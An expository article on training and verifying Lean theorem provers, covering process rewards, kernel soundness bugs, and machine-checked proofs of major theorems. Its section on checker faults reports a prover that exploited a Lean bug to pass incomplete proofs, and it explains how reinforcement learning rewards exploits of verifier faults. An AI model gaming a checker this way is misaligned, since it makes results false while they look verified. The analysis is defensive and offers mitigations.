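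The tactic scores matter most when all four attempts fail. Outcome-only training then gives the model nothing to learn from, while the tactic scores still penalise errors twice as heavily as valid steps.

Kim and Yun treat everything after the first error in a proof as wrong. When they dropped this rule, all four of their benchmark scores fell, by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. The rule does seem harsh on proofs made of separate lemmas, since Lean can often continue past a failed `have` and check the next one, just as it does after a `sorry`.

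### What the tactic scores added

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 examples from the STP data. One was the finished STP model, and the other was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which they had first trained further on STP's proofs. Training took less than a day on four graphics processors, and scoring the tactics added almost no computation. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved with 32 and 64 attempts.

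| Starting model | Reward | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP | No further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| STP | Outcome only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| STP | Outcome and tactic scores | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| STP | The same, but −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek | No further training | 54.9 | 57.2 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
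| DeepSeek | Outcome only | 55.3 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek | Outcome and tactic scores | 56.3 | 57.8 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

The tactic scores raised seven of the eight results compared with outcome-only training and left one unchanged. The largest gain was 1.4 points, or about three of the 244 miniF2F problems. The standard deviations, which were as large as one point, probably reflect repeated sampling from one trained model, so they don't show how much the results would change if Kim and Yun repeated the training.

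The version with equal penalties is the most informative comparison because it gives every tactic in a failed proof the same score, regardless of where the proof went wrong. On miniF2F it did about as well as the full method, which suggests that the gain there came from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic, not from locating the error. On ProofNet the full method was ahead by about one point, or roughly two problems out of 186. This is weak evidence that locating the error helped, and these results contain no other evidence that it did.

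### Potential-based reward shaping

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to add step rewards without changing which behaviour is best. *Potential-based reward shaping* assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards changes in that number:

$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Here s_t is the partial proof before step t, r_t is the original reward, and γ is a factor of at most 1 that discounts later rewards. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged. When γ is 1, the added terms cancel along the proof, leaving only the final potential minus the initial one, so a prover can't earn more by taking a detour or returning to an earlier goal.

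A natural choice of potential is the probability that the prover will complete the proof from the current proof state. Suppose this probability is 0.25 at the start of the five-tactic example. The three `intro` tactics are routine and leave it at 0.25, and `rw [← h]` reduces it to 0. The added rewards are 0, 0, 0, −0.25 and 0. In the correct proof, `rw [h]` might raise the probability to 0.9 and the last tactic to 1. The added rewards would then be 0, 0, 0, 0.65 and 0.1, with nearly all the credit going to `rw [h]`, the step that decided the outcome.

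Kim and Yun present their scores as a rough approximation of this scheme. They don't estimate the probability of success, and they claim no formal guarantee of optimality. The 1999 theorem doesn't cover their method, because it applies only to shaping rewards that depend solely on the states before and after a step. Their score for `intro x` also depends on the rest of the proof, and is 1 if the proof eventually passes and −0.05 if it fails.

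### Rewarding other features of a proof

Ji and colleagues also tried to use more of Lean's output than whether a proof passed, with less success. They trained Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B to write a proof, read Lean's response and revise the proof if it had failed. With a success-or-failure reward, the model's score on miniF2F rose from 63.1% to 68.4% at 32 attempts. Much of that increase came from revision, since the trained model scored 64.7% when only its first proof counted. A model trained by reinforcement learning without feedback from Lean scored 65.5%.

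They then added three bonuses to the reward, one at a time:

| Reward | What the bonus measures | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | No bonus | 68.4% |
| With tactic count | The number of tactics in the proof | 69.2% |
| With automation | How powerful the tactics are on average, with tactics such as `ring` and `linarith` rated highly | 68.0% |
| With goal reduction | The share of open goals that a tactic removes | 67.2% |

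Compared with the plain reward, these results mean about two more problems solved, one fewer and three fewer, respectively. Differences this small could easily be chance. The tactic-count result is also hard to interpret, because Ji and colleagues say that fewer tactics often indicate a more elegant proof, but their printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs.

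These bonuses apply only to successful proofs, so a nearly correct failure earns no more than nonsense, and the problem Kim and Yun set out to solve remains. In this experiment, training that favoured certain kinds of correct proof did not clearly improve the prover.

The goal-reduction bonus shows how a plausible measure can reward the wrong steps. For a tactic that starts with g goals and leaves g′, it is

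$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{g'}{g}\right).$$

In the proof that x² + 2x + 2 is positive, the important step is the `have` line that completes the square. That line and `rw [h]` both earn 0 because the main goal is still open after them. The routine final tactic, `positivity`, earns 1 because it closes the only goal. Starting a proof by induction also earns 0, because it replaces one goal with two, even when the proof requires induction.

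### Estimating how much of a proof remains

A *value estimate* is a prediction of how the rest of an unfinished proof will go. It might be the chance of success or, as in *LeanProgress* (2025), the number of steps left. AlphaProof uses such estimates to guide its search, but Google DeepMind has not released its code or data. NanoProof follows the same approach, and Kripner and Straka have released all of its code and data.

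NanoProof uses one network of about a billion parameters both to propose tactics for the current goal and, as the *critic*, to predict the depth of the rest of the proof. Depth is the longest chain of tactics that remains. If a proof by induction needs one tactic for the base case and four for the inductive case, its depth is 5, counting the induction step itself. Splitting a goal therefore carries no penalty as long as each part is short. The critic assigns a probability to each whole number from 1 to 64, and the system takes the weighted average as its estimate. The search then favours branches with lower estimated depth.

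The critic learns from completed proofs, where the remaining depth at each point is known. Kripner and Straka trained it on 92,927 proof trees extracted from Mathlib, and later added proofs that NanoProof had found. Because all of these examples show provable goals, the critic may be unreliable on goals that have no proof.

NanoProof's own proofs also show how often valid steps achieve nothing. In one typical run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the same path, and the search discarded them. Of the completed proofs with more than one tactic, 59% contained tactics that could be removed. One proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) used 30 tactics, most of which rearranged terms and signs. An automatic procedure cut it to three:

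```lean
rw [← sub_eq_zero]
ring_nf
norm_num
```

Kim and Yun's method would have given all 30 tactics in the full proof a score of 1. NanoProof trains only on the shortened proof. Without the shortening, its critic would have learned that the original goal was 30 tactics from the end.

Kripner and Straka did not test NanoProof without its critic, so the critic's contribution to the results is unknown. They also cite BFS-Prover, whose developers argue that a simple search without a critic can do better than NanoProof's kind of tree search when the model proposing tactics is large.

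A poor estimate can also disrupt a search. *LEVER* (2026) describes a system that looks for proofs with particular qualities, such as citing few results from outside the theorem's subject. At first, the system estimated that every unproved goal would need no outside results. Unproved goals then always scored better than work already done, so the system kept starting again and its search grew enormously. Raising the estimate to four outside results per unproved goal solved the problem.

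### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Kim and Yun give an example of a failure that their scores barely register. The first problem of the 2019 IMO asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers such that

$$f(2a)+2f(b)=f(f(a+b))$$

for all integers a and b. Their trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers, such as (0, 0) and (0, 1), simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. `omega` cannot handle a statement about an unknown function, so it failed. Only `omega` received the larger penalty. The substitutions were all valid, but they had taken the proof in a direction that would not work.

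This is a good reason to keep scores for valid steps below zero when the proof fails. If each valid tactic earned even a small positive reward, a prover could increase its total by substituting more numbers. Under Kim and Yun's rule, padding a failed proof never earns anything. Padding a successful proof could still increase the total, since every tactic in it scores 1, but the average length of the model's proofs stayed stable during training. The reward also has to include the final verdict. When Kim and Yun trained the STP model on tactic scores alone, it solved 56.8% of miniF2F with 64 attempts, compared with 59.2% for the combined reward.

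A language model could judge whether a step is useful as well as valid. In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score a step's mathematical soundness separately from its fit with the current goal, because a true statement may not help at that point in the proof. But such judges make mistakes. Ulusan and colleagues gave models 250 pairs of Lean proofs, one correct and one incorrect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof in both orders of presentation for 59.8% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 9.4%, so a model that can write proofs isn't necessarily good at judging them. Newer models may do better, but judging partial progress is probably harder than this test, because Lean can't supply the right answer for it.

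Developers can also write the warning into the judge's instructions. The judge's prompt in *IneqAgent* (2026) prohibits rewarding longer text, cosmetic edits or removing a `sorry` without a valid proof. But the system's separate rule for detecting a stalled search can count any changed proof that compiles as progress, even if it fills no gaps.

Step signals are most useful when most attempts fail but many begin well, and when the score reflects how close the proof is to completion. Counting accepted tactics or closed goals is easier, but a prover can increase either count without getting closer to a proof. Using the position of an error to guide search is safer than using it as a reward. *VERITAS* (2026) keeps the steps that Lean confirmed before the first error and continues the search from there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover*, similarly rewrote failed proofs from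 the first faulty tactic onwards to produce training data, while keeping a plain outcome reward. If the steps before the error were valid but useless, these methods waste some computation, whereas a process reward that favours such steps trains the prover to write more of them.

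## What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Every training method described so far relies on Lean to check the finished proof. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses, provided that the kernel is *sound*, which means that it never accepts an invalid derivation. This guarantee is the same whether a language model or a famous mathematician wrote the proof.

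Human reviewers can rarely give the same guarantee for a very long proof. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then organised a formal proof, which took from 2003 to 2014.

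The guarantee still leaves four questions open:

- Does the formal statement express the theorem that its title names?
- Does the proof use axioms beyond the standard ones?
- Does the file contain code that interferes with the checking?
- Does the checker have a fault that lets an invalid proof pass?

### Misstated theorems

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. In other words, for every number n there is a larger prime p for which p + 2 is also prime. Here is a faulty Lean statement of the conjecture, with a complete proof of that faulty statement.

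```lean
theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime := by
  intro n
  refine ⟨0, ?_⟩
  intro h
  exact absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The mistake is the arrow after `p > n`, which means "if p is greater than n, then". The proof chooses p = 0, which is never greater than a natural number n, and an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the proof needs no number theory. Replacing the arrow with `∧` ("and") gives the intended conjecture, and this proof then fails. Someone who read only the theorem's name would think Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

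Contradictory assumptions can make a theorem just as empty, since anything follows from them. A wrong definition is harder to notice, because the statement that uses it can look normal. The software company noze, in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, points out that such an error causes no visible failure and leaves a true theorem about something else. So a person has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Even careful readers miss errors, as the 28 corrected statements in PutnamBench show.

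Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem can take little work, even when the proof is long. A formalised library requires much more reading. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how the startup Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry with about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Lean can confirm that each theorem follows from the definitions, but the project is meant to reproduce the original, so every definition and theorem must also be compared with the text.

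### Extra axioms

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from lemmas. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. One treats logically equivalent propositions as equal, another is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third lets related objects count as equal once they are grouped into classes. An author can declare other axioms, including one that asserts the theorem itself. The kernel would accept the resulting proof, but the command would list the extra axiom. It lists a `sorry` as `sorryAx`.

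Searching the source code for `sorry` is an unreliable way to find incomplete proofs. It can raise false alarms, because a file may use `sorry` legitimately. The ten results that noze describes, for example, come with separate files in which it marks theorems for others to check. The search can also miss a real gap. Ren and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had exploited a bug in Lean 4.9.0. In some circumstances Lean failed to warn that a proof was incomplete, so the proof compiled with no visible `sorry`.

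In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) checked the axioms behind every compiled proof in their experiments and found more such cases from the same model on PutnamBench. With 32 attempts per problem, they discarded 4 apparent successes from whole-proof generation and 11 from their own tree search. With 128 attempts, they discarded 8 and 19. They don't claim that the search caused the difference. Their search solved only 36 problems with a different prover and the same 128 attempts, so 19 false successes are enough to distort a comparison between models.

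The kernel worked correctly in these cases. Each proof term recorded its dependence on `sorryAx`, but the software around the kernel did not pass the warning on. An axiom report therefore catches all of these cases.

### The false Collatz disproof

An axiom report does not reveal faults in the kernel itself. The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to refute the conjecture without using `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

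*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes at length from the Lean project's account. Lean's kernel omitted a check on one unusual kind of definition. The old version of nanoda made that check but omitted an unrelated one, and the false proof relied on both omissions. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof and from which every other proposition follows. The developers proposed a fix an hour after his report and released a corrected version the same day.

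The mistake was in the program, not in the logic it implements. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the fault, because an earlier stage of Lean would have caught the error. Only a *metaprogram*, code that builds Lean definitions and proofs, could send the faulty material straight to the kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the incident, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

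### Comparator, exports and independent kernels

A tool called *comparator* addresses several of these problems. It takes a *challenge file* containing the statements to be proved, each with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator checks that the submitted solution proves exactly those statements and uses only the permitted axioms, then passes the proof to one or more kernels. A submission therefore can't change the theorem unnoticed, and readers who want to know what was proved need only read the challenge file and the definitions it uses. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, uses comparator to judge submissions to its *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*.

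Comparator checks an *exported* proof. Lean first writes the definitions and proof terms to a data file, which a separate program then reads. None of the proof author's code runs during this second stage, so it cannot interfere with the kernel. This protected comparator users from a fault described in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026). Patrick Hulin found the fault in July 2026 with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. The Collatz fault was worse because it survived the export. Lean FRO warned that it could affect comparator too, and advised anyone checking possibly dishonest proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

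Using several kernels helps because a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The Collatz episode partly supports this, since the false proof needed two unrelated faults, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. But kernels can share faults. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had copied that part of the design from Lean's kernel. Lean FRO also describes a separate fault that let both Lean and nanoda accept a proof of `False`. Acceptance by two kernels is therefore stronger evidence than acceptance by one, but multiplying their error rates would wrongly assume that their errors are independent.

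A more ambitious defence is to prove that the checker is sound. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an early attempt, a Lean kernel written in Lean with formal proofs that parts of it are correct. The work exposed one soundness bug. Those proofs evidently did not cover the code behind the Collatz fault. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as the set theory behind that formal proof is consistent.

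Even a checker that has been proved sound requires some trust. The compiler used to build it could have a bug, and so could the hardware. Someone also has to read the formal statement of soundness and confirm that it correctly defines soundness. These risks are much smaller than the risk of an unknown error in a proof that nobody has read.

### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

The largest test of these defences began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected with the distribution of the primes. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed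 proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. This one was unusual because others could start checking it immediately, whether or not anyone understood it.

Alpöge did not have to write the formal statement. Mathlib already contained one, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the year before. In ordinary notation, it makes this claim about every complex number s:

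$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

In words, wherever the zeta function is zero, the real part of s is 1/2, with two exceptions. The first is the negative even numbers, the "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis excludes. The second is s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there, and the condition s ≠ 1 excludes it. The statement's meaning also depends on how Mathlib defines the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll's project used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and a badly wrong definition would probably have caused problems in that proof.

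Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, suggested four questions to ask of any result "verified in Lean". According to Xataka, they were whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities addressed the same points in a joint statement on 21 November, endorsed by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports the library. It certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct" (quoted in Mint, 2026). The news agency TASR reports in *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* that dozens of people had independently built the library and obtained the same proof file.

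The most detailed public record is *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The table gives the main results Sutherland had posted there by the evening of 20 November.

| Check | Result | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Broken or missing parts |
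| Axiom report for the five main theorems | Only the three standard axioms | Gaps and added assumptions |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | All 8,322 identical | Altered definitions |
| Compare the five theorems with a challenge file | All matched | A changed theorem |
| Run every module through Lean's kernel again | None rejected | Code that bypassed the kernel |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes | Faults peculiar to Lean's kernel |
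| Check the exported proof with con-leche | Accepted in just over 3 minutes | The same, with a checker that has a soundness proof |
| Check every module with lean4lean | All accepted, five after raising a time limit | Faults in the other checkers |

Only a small part of the proof affects what its theorems say. The five statements in the challenge file and the material they depend on came to 51,692 declarations, compared with 1,468,418 in the full proof. The file imported only Mathlib, so a strange or misleading definition somewhere in Alpöge's 17 million lines could make the proof harder to follow but couldn't change what the final theorem says.

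The checkers are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever starts them, so the checks aren't circular even though Sutherland ran them with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, and the proof also came from Claude. He also published the exported proof and instructions for repeating the tests. The quickest test takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory.

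*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that two of Sutherland's own checks were still running on 22 November: Lean's official kernel on the full exported proof, and comparator from start to finish. The joint statement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), says that the official kernel had by then accepted the exported proof, presumably in someone else's run. It also lists con-ron among the successful checkers. The older version of con-ron that Sutherland tried had declined to process the file because it didn't support one of the definitions, which is different from rejecting the proof.

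The certified theorem could be wrong only if specialists had overlooked an error in Mathlib's definition, or if several checkers, one of which has itself been proved sound, had all missed the same invalid step. According to Xataka, Sutherland put the chance that anything was wrong at approximately zero, which seems reasonable for the hypothesis itself. The certificate also covers the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that generalises the zeta function, but not the broader versions of the hypothesis that mathematicians have proposed for other functions.

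Certification does not by itself bring official recognition. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Riemann hypothesis, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* later reported that the institute had moved it to a category called "Active problems", but this needs confirmation because the article attributes the proof to the wrong mathematician.

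### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A proof is less certain without a formal check. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Mehta gives the number as 719. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

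A reader of an unformalised proof has to check every inference and every earlier result the proof cites, because one false step can invalidate the whole argument. If the result is formalised, the reader can concentrate on the statement, the definitions, the axioms and the checkers. The two kinds of manuscript may look equally convincing, so a count of 722 solved problems would combine claims with very different levels of support.

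A Lean proof supports the formal theorem, but not necessarily the manuscript. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the accompanying paper with the Lean code and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked one of them, and the proof in the paper still needs a human referee.

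Mathematicians have also debated whether the result answers the original Navier–Stokes question. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the community had tested the proof with checkers they had built themselves, and it had passed. This is good evidence that the proof is valid, but it can't settle whether the result answers the original question.

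### Why checker faults matter more in training

A checker fault is unlikely to affect a mathematician who is honestly trying to prove a theorem, because they have no reason to write the peculiar code that triggers it and would probably be suspicious if a hard problem suddenly became easy. Reinforcement learning, however, makes a model more likely to produce whatever the checker accepts, whether or not the proof is valid.

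Suppose a prover hits a fault once in a million attempts. Someone who checks 100 of its proofs has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the fault. A training run as large as STP's, with 241 million attempts, would hit it about 241 times. The fault would also tend to matter most on the hardest statements, because the prover finds few or no correct proofs of them.

The reward calculation then amplifies the accident. If one of 16 attempts at a statement passes, the average reward is 1/16, and the outcome term in the successful attempt's advantage is

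$$\frac{1-\frac{1}{16}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{15}{16}}}=\sqrt{15}\approx 3.9.$$

A correct proof of a statement proved in eight of 16 attempts has an advantage of only 1, so a rare invalid proof of an otherwise unsolved statement gets almost four times as much weight. After enough updates, the invalid proof is no longer rare. Expert iteration has a similar problem because it stores the invalid proof as a successful example and trains on it.

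In self-play, a checker fault can also reward the conjecturer for false statements. Normally it earns nothing for them, because the prover cannot prove them. But if the prover exploits the fault in 3 of 32 attempts, a false conjecture has a pass rate of 9.4%, which is within the range that STP treats as ideal. Both roles could then train on false mathematics while the number of "checked" proofs continued to rise.

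A fault that works only in some circumstances is more dangerous than one that works on every statement, because its effects can look like ordinary progress. The fault in Lean 4.9.0 was of this kind and added a handful of PutnamBench problems to a model's score. A fault that worked on every statement would be easy to notice, since the prover's pass rates would soon approach 100%.

The gap between training and one-off use may also be narrowing, because a model that can look for faults deliberately might exploit one while searching for a single difficult proof, without any further training. Hulin and Kumar both had help from AI in finding the faults. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for the Collatz fault, suggested that it was found so soon after the nanoda fault because models strong enough to find such bugs had become available. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence but could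 not rule out that his model had seen the nanoda report.

Developers can reduce these risks without running every checker on every attempt, which would take a lot of compute when a run produces hundreds of millions of attempts. They can forbid metaprograms in submitted proofs, require an axiom report for each success, and send a sample of the accepted proofs to independent kernels, giving priority to sudden successes on hard problems. Including some statements known to be false would also help, since any accepted proof of one would reveal a fault. If a system tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, as AlphaProof does, developers can similarly check that no statement has both an accepted proof and an accepted disproof.

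If developers find a fault in the checker, they can recheck all the stored proofs with a corrected version and discard those that fail. But a model that has already trained on the invalid proofs may keep writing them. The safest remedy is to retrain from a version of the model that predates the first proof to rely on the fault, which STP's periodic retraining from its base model would allow.

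## Whether people can follow a machine-checked proof

A proof can pass every check in the previous section and still be impossible for a person to follow. A kernel establishes only *validity*, which means that the formal statement follows from the axioms. *Readability* means that someone with the right training can follow the argument and see why the theorem is true. *Faithfulness* means that a text records how the model reached its result.

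A readable proof can be invalid. According to Anthropic's announcement of a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Andrew Wiles presented his first proof of the theorem in 1993, and several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Language models make such errors harder to spot. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, but a model's arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

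A valid proof can also be unfaithful to the reasoning that produced it. A model may try many approaches, find one that works and write it up in a tidy order, much as mathematicians do. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs often departed from the plan that the model had written just before them. Lean doesn't detect such departures because it checks only the proof.

### Making the steps visible

Automated tactics often produce valid proofs that explain nothing. Here is a theorem about integers with a one-word proof.

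```lean
theorem no_solution (a b : ℤ) : 6 * a + 9 * b ≠ 20 := by
  omega
```

Lean accepts this proof, so the equation 6a + 9b = 20 has no integer solution, but the proof doesn't show a reader why. The following version proves the same statement with explicit claims.

```lean
theorem no_solution_explained (a b : ℤ) : 6 * a + 9 * b ≠ 20 := by
  intro h
  have common_factor : 6 * a + 9 * b = 3 * (2 * a + 3 * b) := by ring
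  have three_divides : (3 : ℤ) ∣ 20 := by
    rw [← h, common_factor]
    exact dvd_mul_right 3 (2 * a + 3 * b)
  norm_num at three_divides
```

Suppose `h` is true, so a and b solve the equation. The left side is a multiple of 3, so 3 would have to divide 20, which is false. A reader can now check each claim by hand, see where the proof uses `h`, and work out which other right-hand sides the argument rules out. It rules out any number that is not a multiple of 3, but not 21, because a = 2 and b = 1 give 12 + 9.

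The longer proof is easier to follow than `omega` because it states its intermediate claims in full, gives them meaningful names and leaves only routine calculation to the tactics. It is no more certain, and it doesn't show how a model found the result, since a model could have got `omega` to work and added the explanation afterwards. Long proofs are easier to follow when each result depends directly on only a few others and a map shows which results use which. A reader who doubts one lemma can then look at that lemma and the results it uses directly, and rely on Lean for the rest.

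*IsaMini* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains four proofs that √2 is irrational, each in a different proof language. The Coq proof is a list of tactics, and its central line introduces the numbers 3q − 2p and 3p − 4q without explanation. The reader has to work out that these numbers give a smaller solution of p² = 2q², and that repeating the step would give smaller and smaller solutions forever, which is impossible for positive whole numbers. The proof in Isar, Isabelle's usual proof language, assumes that √2 = m/n in lowest terms and follows the same argument as the earlier sketch for √10. It states each main claim, such as that 2 divides m, and automated provers fill in the details between the claims.

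### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Wiles published a correct 129-page proof in 1995. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people contributed no mathematics and wrote only one line of Lean, which stated the theorem. They occasionally suggested what to tackle first or encouraged the agents.

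The result has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines, of which about 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. Comparator and nanoda both accepted it. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, also compiled the code and ran comparator on it. He reports this in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena.

Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a shared *dependency graph*. Each node is a theorem statement with a description in ordinary language, and it links to the statements its proof uses. An agent proving a theorem could assume the linked statements while other agents proved them, as with the subgoals of a proof sketch.

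The top of the graph closely follows Wiles's argument. If Fermat's equation had a solution, mathematicians could use it to build an *elliptic curve*, the set of points satisfying a certain kind of cubic equation. Wiles's method shows that this curve would match a *modular form*, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Ken Ribet would then imply that another modular form of a particular kind exists, but there are no forms of that kind.

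### What a dependency graph lets people audit

Suppose a mathematician doubts the step that uses Ribet's theorem. With the graph, they can find the theorem's formal statement, compare it with the published one and see which results the proof depends on. They don't have to read the other 29,510 theorems, because Lean has checked that each one follows from the ones it depends on. The graph also limits the effect of a mistaken statement. On the ninth day, the agents discovered that one statement was false as written. They corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it in under three hours.

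But a node with a familiar name may not contain the familiar theorem. Claude proved the results of Ribet, Mazur, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the special cases that the argument needs. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared selected statements with the papers behind them and found further differences. The exposition that Claude followed defines an elliptic curve as modular if it has one of several equivalent geometric properties, while the Lean code defines it as modular if certain numbers calculated from the curve match the coefficients of a modular form. Asher found no formal proof connecting the two definitions.

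Asher found no mathematical error, but AI agents made the comparisons and covered only part of the proof. The differences cannot weaken the final theorem, whose statement mentions only whole numbers and powers. But they matter to anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate result, because the result may prove less than its name implies.

Size is another limit. Reading all 29,511 statements at five minutes each would take about 2,460 hours, more than a year of full-time work. That estimate excludes the supporting lemmas, which number about 18 per theorem.

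The proofs inside the nodes are even harder to read. Anthropic later asked Claude to compare its work with Imperial's, and Claude's assessment includes the heading "Not readable as mathematics". Anthropic had removed the agents' comments before release because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. The supporting lemmas have machine-made names. Roughly two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The agents proved each node in isolation, which let so many of them work at once but also caused this repetition.

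The graph is also a poor record of how the agents found the proof, because the finished version shows only the final arrangement of links. On the seventh day, the number of proved theorems in the graph fell because the agents had rearranged the links.

### Blueprints written for people

Mathematicians usually plan a large formalisation with a *blueprint*, a map of the statements to formalise and how they depend on one another. Like Prove2Me's graph, a blueprint divides up the work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes one for the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Volunteers took goals from the blueprint when they had a few free hours, and participants in a 2025 workshop finished the rest.

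People also write blueprints for other people to read, so they choose steps that make sense to a mathematician. The blueprint for the initial phase of the Imperial project is 86 pages long, and the opening reduction in Claude's proof follows it. From there, Claude followed the literature of the 1990s and proved only what it needed, while Imperial is formalising a more modern proof and writing general results for Mathlib.

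Anthropic did publish some help for readers, including a written walk-through, a file that lists how strong each named result is, and web pages that Buzzard found easier to explore than the code. But Buzzard has promised his funders a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one. He considers the formalisation a major advance in what machines can do, but says on Xena that mathematically we learn "essentially nothing" from it. He was already 99.9% sure the theorem's proof was sound, and as far as he can tell the Lean version adds no new ideas to it.

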